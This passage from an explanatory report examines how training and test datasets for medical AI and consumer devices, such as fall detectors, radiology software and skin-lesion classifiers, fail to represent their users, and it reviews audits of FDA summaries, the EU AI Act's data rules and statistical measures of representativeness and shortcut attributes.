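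The real falls were a selected sample too. Nearly all came from nine people with one rare disease, so they carry less information than falls from as many different people would. The researchers recorded 18 of the 32 falls with a sensor setting that could not register more than 2 g, and they dropped the three falls that exceeded this limit, leaving 29. Threshold algorithms catch hard impacts like these most easily, but even if every algorithm had caught all three, the average sensitivity would have risen only from 57% to 61%. Bagalà and colleagues believe their conclusions may hold for older people generally. That seems likely for the main finding, since falls beside a bed are common in any hospital, but the 57% figure is specific to these patients.

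### Later work with real falls

Acted falls are more useful if they copy how older people fall. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) describes a model trained on laboratory falls based on the most common circumstances in which older people fall. It detected eight of ten real falls and raised one to four false alarms a day. The researchers attribute part of the improvement over earlier detectors to the better training falls, but they had also switched from fixed thresholds to machine learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. With only ten real falls, the true sensitivity could be from about 45% to 97%.

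*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) found 22 articles that met its criteria for real-world evaluation. It noted a shift toward real data, although most development and testing had still relied on simulations. The supply of real falls has grown slowly. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) used 143 falls from the FARSEEING repository, the largest collection at the time. The 2026 experiment by Aderinola and colleagues, described earlier, used 208.

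Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls would take 100,000 days of monitoring, or 10,000 separate recording periods with a sensor whose battery lasts ten days. Recording acted falls is much quicker but still laborious. *Enhancing Wearable Fall Detection System via Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that recording 40 people for one collection took a month. The researchers used artificially generated data because they considered it impossible to collect real falls in large numbers.

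A device maker can therefore choose between a large set of falls by people unlike its users and a small set by people who resemble them. The small set may still be unrepresentative, because people who fall often enough to be worth recording tend to be patients with particular diseases. A healthy 80-year-old who falls once in three years is unlikely to appear in either kind of dataset.

### Where people and recordings drop out

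The people in a dataset usually live near the institution that compiled it. In *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) could locate the patients in 56 studies of diagnostic models. Forty of those studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. The researchers found no patients from 34 states. Geography matters because hospitals elsewhere may have different scanners and see different diseases.

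No later study has repeated the count in the same way, but newer reviews suggest that the data still come from a narrow range of places. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 555 brain-imaging models, most of which relied almost exclusively on data from high-income regions. It also reports that 97 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024 came from companies outside the United States. The data for those devices may include too few American patients, while a hospital in Africa or South Asia would have the opposite problem with an American product.

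Researchers exclude some of the people they can reach. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined the entry criteria of 34 registered trials of AI devices. Nearly all the trials excluded children. Five of the 12 heart-device trials (42%) excluded pregnant women, though that percentage is rough because there were so few trials. Trials also often excluded people who did not speak English and people with mental impairments, especially in neurology. There can be good reasons for these rules, including safety and the difficulty of obtaining valid consent, but they leave the maker without evidence for patients on whom doctors may use the device. Abulibdeh and colleagues give the example of heart monitors in obstetric emergencies.

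Other datasets are open to anyone who wants to contribute, so their makeup depends on who volunteers. Google Speech Commands is the clearest example among voice datasets, with female speakers making up only about 30% of its training data. That figure comes from Hutiri and colleagues, who had crowd workers judge speakers' sex by ear. Listeners can make a fair guess at sex from a one-second recording of a single word, but they would struggle to identify a speech disorder or a first language. The dataset could have other imbalances that are just as large and much harder to find.

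People who decline to take part are harder to study because they leave no recording. A hospital can at least count refusals and compare the ages of those who agreed and those who refused, but the compilers of an open online collection don't know who saw the invitation and ignored it. Other people join but later drop out. Bagalà and colleagues expect this in long studies of falls, since participants have to keep wearing and charging a sensor for months before a fall occurs.

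A dataset may be recorded on different equipment from what customers use. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (2025) describes models trained on recordings from the Empatica, a watch with clinical-grade sensors. The models' accuracy can fall considerably on ordinary smartwatches, which have noisier sensors and take readings at less regular intervals. Such a dataset may include people of every age and build and still contain no examples of the signals that customers' watches will produce.

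The same problem occurs with scanners. In Japan, the makers of three of 20 approved radiology products published results by scanner brand, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*. One, which looks for lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. Its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across brands. Hospitals with different scanners may also have different patients, so the scanner may not explain the whole difference.

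Analysts filter the data after it is recorded. Bagalà and colleagues began with 10,050 one-minute segments in which nobody had reported a fall, and removed those with little movement, which left 1,170. This was sensible, because any algorithm can distinguish a sleeping person from a falling one, but it has a large effect on the result. The best algorithm raised 39 false alarms, all in the remaining segments, so it correctly classified 96.7% of them as non-falls. Counting all 10,050 segments would have raised that figure to 99.6%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know about the filter cannot compare either with a figure from another study. The number of false alarms per day does not depend on the filter.

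Aderinola and colleagues applied a similar filter, a 1.4 g cutoff, to their non-falls. Such a cutoff can exclude people even if the analyst means only to remove uninformative recordings. Someone who walks slowly with a frame may seldom exceed 1.4 g, and would then contribute few or no examples of ordinary movement.

Labelling removes or misclassifies further cases. In Bagalà and colleagues' study, patients or their relatives reported when each fall had happened. If they forgot to report a fall, the analysis counted that minute as ordinary activity, so an algorithm that detected the fall would have been marked as raising a false alarm. Patients who live alone or have poor memory probably leave more falls unreported, although they would benefit most from a detector. In medical imaging, patients whom doctors never send for a biopsy have no confirmed diagnosis to use as a label.

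Finally, developers reuse existing datasets and so inherit earlier decisions about recruitment, equipment and filtering. FARSEEING has become a standard source of data on real falls because there are few alternatives. Its falls come from only 92 people, so teams that use it test their detectors on largely the same people. If several detectors do well, that is weaker evidence that they work for older people in general than the number of studies might suggest.

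### Public records of medical devices

Outsiders can rarely inspect the data used to develop a finished product. Makers of voice assistants and watches have no general duty to describe their datasets. In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it authorizes. Most AI medical devices reach the market through the agency's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Several teams have reviewed these summaries for information about patients.

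*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* describes an early count by the news organization STAT of 161 AI products authorized between 2012 and 2020. Only 73 had public documents stating how many patients were used for validation. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* describes a later study of 151 imaging algorithms.

Two larger audits covered almost the same list of devices, those authorized from 1995 to 2023: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* and *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* extended the period to August 2024, and Almarie and colleagues looked only at devices authorized in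 2024.

Chen and colleagues (2025) covered only Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, and searched journal articles as well as FDA summaries. OPEN MINDS, a health care consultancy, and HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported their results. Abulibdeh and colleagues wanted to find out how many devices had a registered clinical trial.

| Devices | Authorized | Audit | Finding |
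|---|---|---|---|
| 161 AI products | 2012–2020 | STAT | 13 gave a breakdown by gender, 7 by race |
| 151 imaging algorithms | 2008–2021 | AuntMinnie | 4% gave participants' demographics |
| 691 | 1995–July 2023 | *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 95.5% gave no demographic characteristics |
| 692 | 1995–2023 | Muralidharan and colleagues | 3.6% gave race or ethnicity |
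| 903 | Up to August 2024 | *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* | 55.9% reported a clinical performance study |
| 168 | 2024 | Almarie and colleagues | 43.5% gave sex, 15.5% race or ethnicity |
| 24 for dementia | Before August 2025 | Chen and colleagues | 12 had no information on training or validation data |
| 1,357 | Up to December 5, 2025 | Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 had a linked registered trial |

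Most devices appear in several rows, so the rows are not independent. For example, a brain-imaging product for dementia that was authorized in 2019 could appear in seven of the eight.

### Why the figures differ

The two audits of about 690 devices probably differed in what they counted as demographic information. The first found that 95.5% of summaries lacked it, while *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* gives a figure of 77.9% for the second, by Muralidharan and colleagues. The first audit found demographic information for 31 devices and gives the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities for all 31. It also found 49 devices with separate results for men and women, so it apparently did not count a summary that described patients by sex alone as reporting demographics. If "demographic" mostly meant race and ethnicity, the share of summaries reporting it is similar in the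 two audits, at 4.5% in the first and 3.6% in the second.

Almarie and colleagues' paper has a similar ambiguity. They write in the abstract that 15.5% of devices had demographic data, but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. The figure is 45.8% when sex is included.

Percentages can also have different denominators. In the study of 903 devices, 28.7% of the clinical performance studies had information on sex subgroups, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. That is 145 studies, or 16% if the denominator is all 903 devices. The second figure is lower because many devices had no clinical study or had a summary that did not mention one.

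Some of the differences reflect real change. In the 691-device audit, 2.5% of devices authorized before 2021 had results for separate demographic groups, compared with 19.3% of those authorized from 2021 onward. Race or ethnicity appeared in 3.6% of summaries up to 2023 and in 15.5% in 2024. Different teams produced the last two figures, so part of that increase could be due to how they read the summaries. Still, both comparisons show increases large enough to make an average going back to 1995 a poor guide to a new device.

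Abulibdeh and colleagues found their 34 trials by looking for trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary did not cite. They describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their own breakdown classifies four as retrospective. The figure is best understood as a count of trials that a reader can trace from the FDA's website. Radiology had by far the most devices, with 1,059, but only three traceable trials.

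### What the summaries cannot show

When a device's public summary has no information on race, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether the manufacturer never recorded race or tested the device on a carefully balanced group of patients and gave the FDA a full breakdown. The audits count both cases in the same way. The 691-device audit acknowledges that summaries may omit information the FDA received, and Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing public evidence doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight.

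The audits therefore measure what the public can learn and cannot be used to estimate how many devices had skewed data. Gaps in public information are still a serious problem for a hospital that wants to know whether a product was tested on patients like its own. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little help in assessing fairness.

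Even a summary that gives demographics may not show whether the data were representative. For 13 of the 31 devices with figures on race or ethnicity, minority groups made up less than 20% of participants. Whether that is too few depends on who has the disease and where hospitals will use the device. The figures also tend to describe the patients in the final test, and the training data may have been quite different. They don't cover factors such as scanner brand or disease severity, which can matter more than age or sex for some products.

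Small samples also make it hard to measure a device's error rate for smaller groups of patients. Fewer than half of the 691 summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. If 5% of the patients belong to a particular group, a sample of 300 includes 15 of them. An error rate published for those 15 would be too imprecise to be of much use.

Almarie and colleagues found that 30 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 had a labeled indication for children. The indication determines whom the manufacturer may market the device for, but readers can't tell from it how many children were in the training or validation set.

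### Published studies of radiology products

Journal articles are another source, and they often contain more detail than an FDA summary. For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 published studies that tested radiology products on new patients. The studies covered 252 products on sale in the United States or Europe.

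Of the 545 studies in the review, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age group or race. Only 77 reported both the numbers and separate results for the groups. Race was reported least often, with 45 studies giving patient numbers by race and eight of those also giving separate results. The review drew wider attention in September 2026 through a news release, Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). The release gives the impression that all 545 studies reported demographic data, but 153 did not.

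Journal articles describe patients far more often than FDA summaries do, but they seldom report how well the product worked for each demographic group. This may be because medical papers routinely include a table of patients' ages and sexes, while separate results require extra analysis and enough patients in each group.

Walston and colleagues found no clear sign that newer studies were more likely to include subgroup results. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so the data are compatible with either no improvement or fairly rapid improvement. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference, but that estimate was even less precise.

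Without subgroup results, a reader can only work out how bad things might be. Let *S* be the overall sensitivity and *x* a group's share of the patients who have the disease. In the worst case, every patient whom the product missed belonged to that group. The group's sensitivity would then be

1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Walston and colleagues applied this to Lunit Insight CXR, a product for chest X-rays that had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of patients on average, so the sensitivity for women could have been as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group with 14% of the patients, the typical share of Asian patients in the datasets that gave race, the lower limit is zero. The product could in theory have missed every one of them and still scored 84%.

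These figures are worst-case limits, and nothing suggests that the product performed this badly for any group. The calculation uses each group's share of all patients, but sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease. If women made up less than 47% of those patients, the limit for women would be lower than 66%.

Even a study that reports results by sex may have too few patients to detect a difference. Walston and colleagues calculate that, for tuberculosis software with a sensitivity of about 90%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, a study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Walston and colleagues examined 21 tuberculosis datasets, and 14 may have been too small by this standard. Comparisons involving smaller groups than men and women need even more data. A group that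 makes up 5% of the patients would need a dataset roughly ten times as large.

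## Measuring whether a dataset is representative and complete

Even if a manufacturer published every figure that the audits looked for, a hospital would still have to decide whether those figures were good enough. That depends on what "representative" means, and people use the word in conflicting ways.

William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined the phrase "representative sample" in four papers in 1979 and 1980 and found six uses of it. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their list to machine learning. Some writers use the phrase as praise, without evidence. Others mean that no selection effect was at work or that the examples are typical. Some use it as a placeholder and explain their sampling method later. The remaining two uses, miniature and coverage, matter most for devices. A miniature contains each group in the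 same proportion as the target population, while a dataset with coverage contains enough of every relevant group, whatever the proportions.

Many epidemiologists instead judge a sample by its purpose. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) explains that they consider a sample representative only if it supports the particular conclusion researchers want to draw.

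A dataset can satisfy one of these meanings but not another. Suppose a voice device's users have five accents, and only 1% of users have the rarest one. A dataset of 1,000 recordings that matches the users' mix of accents exactly has only ten recordings of the rarest accent, too few to measure its error rate. A dataset with 200 recordings of each accent covers them all but makes the rarest accent 20 times as common as it really is. Neither dataset is suitable if the speakers were recorded in a silent booth and the device is for noisy kitchens.

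Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off with US census records from California. They trained a simple model on samples of 31,306 people to predict income from nine traits, such as age, education and weekly working hours. To make a miniature of the population, they divided it into 54 groups by age, sex and race and drew from each in proportion to its size. For coverage, they favored people with unusual combinations of traits.

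| | Miniature | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in California (mean squared error) | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| Mismatch with the population in weekly working hours | 0.07 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Racial diversity (entropy, at most 2.20) | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Gap in predictions between White and Native American people | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The coverage sample raised the error in California by 5%. But when the researchers applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of those 50 places, and by an average of 4% across all 50. Its predictions also differed less between White and Native American people, but that does not prove that they were more accurate for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the California data. How much coverage raises the error also depends on the method. Another technique, which picks people who differ as much as possible from one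 another, raised the California error by only 1%.

A maker can often make a validation set both complete and representative. It can collect enough cases from every group, then reweight them to match the groups' proportions in use, as described earlier, to estimate the overall error rate.

### The wording of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant for, and take account of the places and conditions in which it will be used. A maker can combine several datasets to meet these requirements. It must also identify any gaps that would prevent it from complying and work out how to address them. The European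 Commission's *Article 10* page gives the full wording, including the July 2026 amendments.

The article sets no minimum count or ratio, and it does not specify whether a representative dataset should be a miniature of the population or cover its variety. Its references to purpose and setting are closest to the epidemiologists' meaning. A summary on the Commission's page leaves out the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

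Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most of them do not exist yet. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, and those for a separate list of high-risk uses from December 2, 2027.

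Many devices will be partly or wholly outside Article 10 of the AI Act. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 10 does not apply directly to products in Section B of the act's first annex, where the 2024 version placed cars. For products in Section A, which in that version included medical devices, the amended text lets the Commission limit Article 10 if product law already gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify where. The amendments also keep components that serve only for convenience or general assistance out of the high-risk class, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. That probably exempts the keyword spotter in a kitchen speaker.

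To compare groups, a maker may need to know users' race or health, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive. The original Article 10 of the AI Act let makers of high-risk systems process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. The amendments deleted the paragraph that allowed this, and Article 10 now refers to a new Article 4a instead.

### Ratios, counts and distances

The simplest measure of representativeness is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The table applies this ratio to a hypothetical fall detector for older people, trained on 1,000 examples.

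| Age | Share of users | Share of examples | Ratio | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 50% | 70% | 1.40 | 700 |
| 75–84 | 35% | 25% | 0.71 | 250 |
| 85 and over | 15% | 5% | 0.33 | 50 |

The oldest users have a third of the examples that proportional representation would give them. But if the developer has set a minimum of 30 examples per group, the dataset fully covers the three age bands. The developer can meet this minimum without knowing how common any group is, but has to justify the number. Thirty examples may be enough to notice that a model fails completely for a group, but far too few to train on.

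*Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) uses a different ratio, the representation rate, which divides a group's count by the count of the largest group. In the paper's example, a dataset has 500 patients with mild disease, 150 with moderate and 250 with severe, so the rate for moderate disease is 150/500, or 0.3. That group also falls below the example's minimum of 200. But the representation rate measures balance between the groups and doesn't compare the dataset with the target population. If 10% of real patients had moderate disease, the dataset would overrepresent them, with 17% of its records.

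Other measures compare whole distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between each age band's share of the dataset and its share of the users. For the fall detector, this is ½ × (20 + 10 + 10), or 20 percentage points, which is the fraction of examples that would have to move to another age band to match the users. The earth mover's distance also includes how far those examples would have to move. In this case, 10% of the examples would move up by one band and 10% by two, an average of 0.3 bands across the dataset, or about three years.

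The earth mover's distance needs a meaningful scale, such as years or hours. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also calculated it for race and got 1.3 for their coverage sample. If the calculation had treated all races as equally far apart, the distance could not have exceeded 1, so it must have used the categories' code numbers as a scale. A different numbering would have given a different result.

The total variation distance between a dataset and the user population can be small even when the dataset leaves out a whole group. If that group makes up 1% of users and the dataset is otherwise perfect, the distance is only one percentage point. A dataset can also match the users on each trait separately but miss some combinations of traits. Suppose that half the users are men and half are over 75, with every combination equally common. A dataset of older men and younger women in equal numbers would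 match the users exactly on both sex and age, but contain no older women or younger men.

Completeness needs separate measures, such as the fraction of required groups that reach the minimum count and the fraction of records in which each required attribute is present. HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 skin images, does not record skin tone, so its completeness for that attribute is zero. A developer cannot use it to calculate error rates by skin tone, even if it includes many patients with dark skin.

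In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) collected 60 measures of data quality for medical AI, with decision trees for choosing among them. Their framework has 26 aspects of quality, but they found mainly quantitative measures for only 14. They advise against calculating all 60 measures, because many need information that a developer may not have, such as repeated measurements or labels from several people.

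### When nobody has counted the users

To calculate ratios and distances, a developer needs to know the composition of the target population. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, detecting bias in an entire test set requires a good estimate of how each feature is distributed in that population. For a hospital product, this estimate may come from the records of everyone scanned at the hospital.

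There is no census of the people who use a particular smartwatch or smart speaker. A national census covers all residents, and smartwatch buyers may be younger and richer than the general population. Sales records identify the buyer, who may have bought the watch for a parent. Usage data cover only owners who agree to share them, and may miss people who stopped using the product because it worked badly for them. A small random survey of owners is usually better. If a group makes up 10% of owners, a random survey with 400 respondents can estimate that share to within about three percentage points, provided that most of the people contacted reply.

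A new product has no owners to survey, so its maker has to decide whom the device is for and use the best available figures for those people, such as hospital statistics on who falls. The maker can also report results for a range of assumptions about who the users will be. In the earlier example, the device errs on 20% of one group's cases and 3% of everyone else's. If that group makes up 5% to 20% of users, the overall error rate is about 3.9% to 6.4%.

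Some checks need no outside data. The pathology recommendations suggest comparing subsets of a test set with the whole. For example, the mix of slide scanners should be the same for patients of all ages, whereas the mix of diagnoses may differ. If most of the older patients' slides came from one scanner, a developer couldn't tell whether a high error rate for those patients was due to age or to the scanner. This check wouldn't show whether the whole test set had too few older patients.

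### Too many combinations, too few cases

Suppose a device reads the wearer's pulse with a camera, and its maker wants the dataset to cover five skin tones, two sexes, four age bands, five device models and four lighting conditions. That makes 5 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 800 combinations, or 24,000 cases with 30 per combination.

The maker would also have to recruit people for specific combinations of traits, because some combinations are very rare in a random sample. For example, if 5% of users have the rarest skin tone, 50% are women, 10% are in the oldest age band, 5% have the oldest device and 10% use their device in the dark, then one case in 80,000 has all five traits, assuming the traits are independent. The maker would need 2.4 million random cases to expect 30 of them.

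Checking one attribute at a time needs far fewer cases. As few as 150 well-chosen cases could include at least 30 for each skin tone, sex, age band, device and lighting condition, but they would leave at least 650 of the 800 combinations empty. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a similar problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers who tried to balance its pictures of people could do so for only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few images in each category.

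Even 30 cases give only a rough estimate. If the device detects the pulse correctly in 27 of 30, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%, a range that could include both unacceptable and excellent performance. Walston and colleagues' target of estimating tuberculosis software's performance to within five percentage points required 139 patients per group. At 139 cases each, 800 combinations would require more than 111,000 cases.

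Makers therefore have to choose which combinations matter. Dark skin, an old sensor and poor light may interact, because all three can reduce the light that reaches the camera. The user's sex may not affect that interaction. If the maker checks sex separately, 400 combinations remain. This choice relies on the maker's understanding of how the sensor works, which could be wrong.

Driving systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Engineers define the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, called its operational design domain, and classify recordings by scenario within it. Six road types, five kinds of weather, four light levels, six kinds of other road user and five maneuvers give 3,600 scenarios. Engineers often simplify the task by counting pairs of conditions, such as rain with a cyclist. There are only 269 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can contain them all.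 But a dataset that covers every pair can still lack combinations of three conditions. For example, it could include pedestrians at night, pedestrians in rain and rain at night, but no pedestrians on a rainy night.

The list of scenarios may be incomplete. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a statistical method for estimating how much is missing. The chance that the next case will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If a fleet records 10,000 encounters and 150 types occur only once, about 1.5% of future encounters will be of types it has not recorded. The estimate holds only if future driving resembles past driving. It could be very low for a fleet that has driven only in Arizona, even if the fleet's data include no driving in snow.

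### Attributes that give away the answer

Counts and ratios describe who is in a dataset but not what a model could learn from an imbalance. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method for finding attributes that a model could use as shortcuts, such as the ruler in the photographs of melanomas. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute on utility and detectability.

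Utility measures how much an attribute helps to predict the correct label. The calculation uses mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that half the photographs show melanoma, and that a ruler appears in 60% of those and 20% of the others. The chance of melanoma is then 75% with a ruler and 33% without. Without looking for a ruler, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing whether there is one reduces it to 0.88 bits, so the utility is 0.12. G-AUDIT also adjusts this figure for the number of categories and for associations that arise by chance.

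An attribute can be a shortcut only if the model can detect it in the input. To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues divide the dataset into several parts. They train a separate model on all but one part to predict the attribute from the images, apply it to the remaining part, and repeat until they have a prediction for every image. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values of the attribute.

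A complication is that the disease itself can reveal the attribute. If melanoma is more common in older patients, a model could predict age from signs of melanoma alone. The researchers therefore train separate age-predicting models on malignant and benign images. They do this only when the labeled condition causes the input's appearance. If the inputs instead lead to the label, as when illness leads to death, separating cases by outcome could create a false association, as in Berkson's hospital example.

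The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, leaving out any image with missing attribute values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

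The year and the original image size scored highest on both measures, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. The models could infer the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin color would have missed these attributes.

To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis. They trained a model at each level of correlation, then tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. When the mark was as useful for predicting the diagnosis as the real attributes, the AUC fell by up to about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was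 perfectly visible and always misleading in the test.

They also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes, used to train models that recognize stigmatizing language about patients. For two of the three tasks, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still work differently by race, because about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

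The third dataset had 34,386 records of intensive-care patients and was used to predict which of them would die. Drug treatments, ventilator use and missing temperature readings were all highly detectable. This is less surprising than the result for images, because a missing temperature appears in the table as a special value. The researchers then tested how easily they could recover each attribute from the inner workings of a trained mortality model. The ranking was similar to G-AUDIT's, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. Some attributes were useful enough to lower AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case.

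An attribute can score high because it is medically relevant. Patients on ventilators are more likely to die, for example, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a model should use that fact. A group can also have too few examples even when the score is low. If every patient in a dataset had light skin, skin color would have a utility of zero, because an attribute that never varies cannot help to predict anything. G-AUDIT therefore complements measures of coverage but cannot replace them.

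### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of X-ray software for detecting a collapsed lung, where researchers found the shortcut by looking through images. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray but unlikely to have its own column in a dataset. If a model relies on the drain, it will do worse for patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

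Developers can search for such groups automatically. They run the model on labelled validation examples and record the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each example. A clustering program then groups examples with similar numbers. The developers rank the clusters by error rate and check what the examples in the worst ones have in common. In the X-ray example, they might notice that one cluster consists of collapsed lungs without drains.

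Such searches produce false findings because some groups have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 800 groups, and a developer tests 30 cases from each. About 21 groups will show seven or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 23%. Flagging only groups with seven or more errors would also miss real problems. A group with a true error rate of 20%, twice the average, has only a 39% chance of reaching seven errors.

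If the developer raises the threshold to 12 errors, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the 800 groups will reach it by luck. But a group with a true error rate of 20% then also has only a 1% chance of reaching it. Clustering can produce more false findings than this calculation suggests if the program uses the errors themselves to set the group boundaries.

The best remedy is to test the candidate groups on fresh data. The developer can use the seven-error threshold to pick candidates, then collect 200 new cases from each and look for 30 or more errors. This second test would confirm about 97% of the candidates with a true error rate of 20% and about 2% of those with a rate of 10%, so usually at most one of the 21 false findings would remain. It would not find real problems that the first search missed. It also requires a description of each group clear enough for someone to find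 new members, which can be difficult to write for a cluster of vaguely similar images.

A search for clusters in a validation set cannot find a population that is missing from the set. For example, untreated patients cannot form a cluster if the set has none of their X-rays.

### Judging a dataset by the model it produces

Morales-Forero and colleagues propose measuring results instead of the makeup of the data. They call their measure predictive representativity. For a group *S* in a population *P*, it is

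PR = *M*(*S*) − *M*(*P*),

where *M* is any measure of performance, such as sensitivity. Experts set a tolerance in advance, and the model passes for that group if the difference is within it.

The researchers trained five standard image networks on HAM10000, whose images come from Austria and Australia. Earlier work had put the dataset's ratio of lighter to darker skin at about 20 to 1. The researchers cite a similar ratio for the incidence of melanoma, so by their account the dataset roughly matched people with the disease in skin tone. They then tested the networks on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, 107 of lesions on lighter skin and 58 on darker skin. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet50, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

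| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions detected | 70 of 79 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| False alarms on benign lesions | 8 of 28 (29%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 90% | 48% |

Morales-Forero and colleagues emphasize the large gap in precision they found with all five networks. Low precision means many false alarms, but they interpret the gap as a sign that the networks are more likely on darker skin to mistake cancer for a harmless lesion. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions detected, measures missed cancers.

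Most of the precision gap also comes from the mix of cases. In the test images, 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 33% on darker skin. When fewer lesions are malignant, a larger share of alarms is false, even if the network works equally well. With the lighter group's mix, ResNet50's precision on darker skin would have been about 84%, close to the 90% on lighter skin.

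The remaining evidence of a gap is weaker. ResNet50 missed a larger share of cancers on darker skin, but there were only 19 malignant lesions in that group, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 57% to 91%. MobileNetV2 had a higher sensitivity on darker skin than on lighter skin. VGG16 classified every benign lesion on darker skin as malignant, but it did the same with 25 of the 28 on lighter skin, so it performed poorly on both groups. The networks may well work worse on darker skin, but this test set is too small to show by how much.

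Predictive representativity has a practical advantage because users care more about errors than about a dataset's makeup. But it requires a labelled test set that records each person's group and has enough cases from every group. HAM10000 could not provide this, so the researchers had to collect images in Bogotá. The labels must also be equally reliable for each group, but biopsies had confirmed only some of the diagnoses for the new images. A maker can calculate the measure only after training a model, when collecting more data may be expensive.

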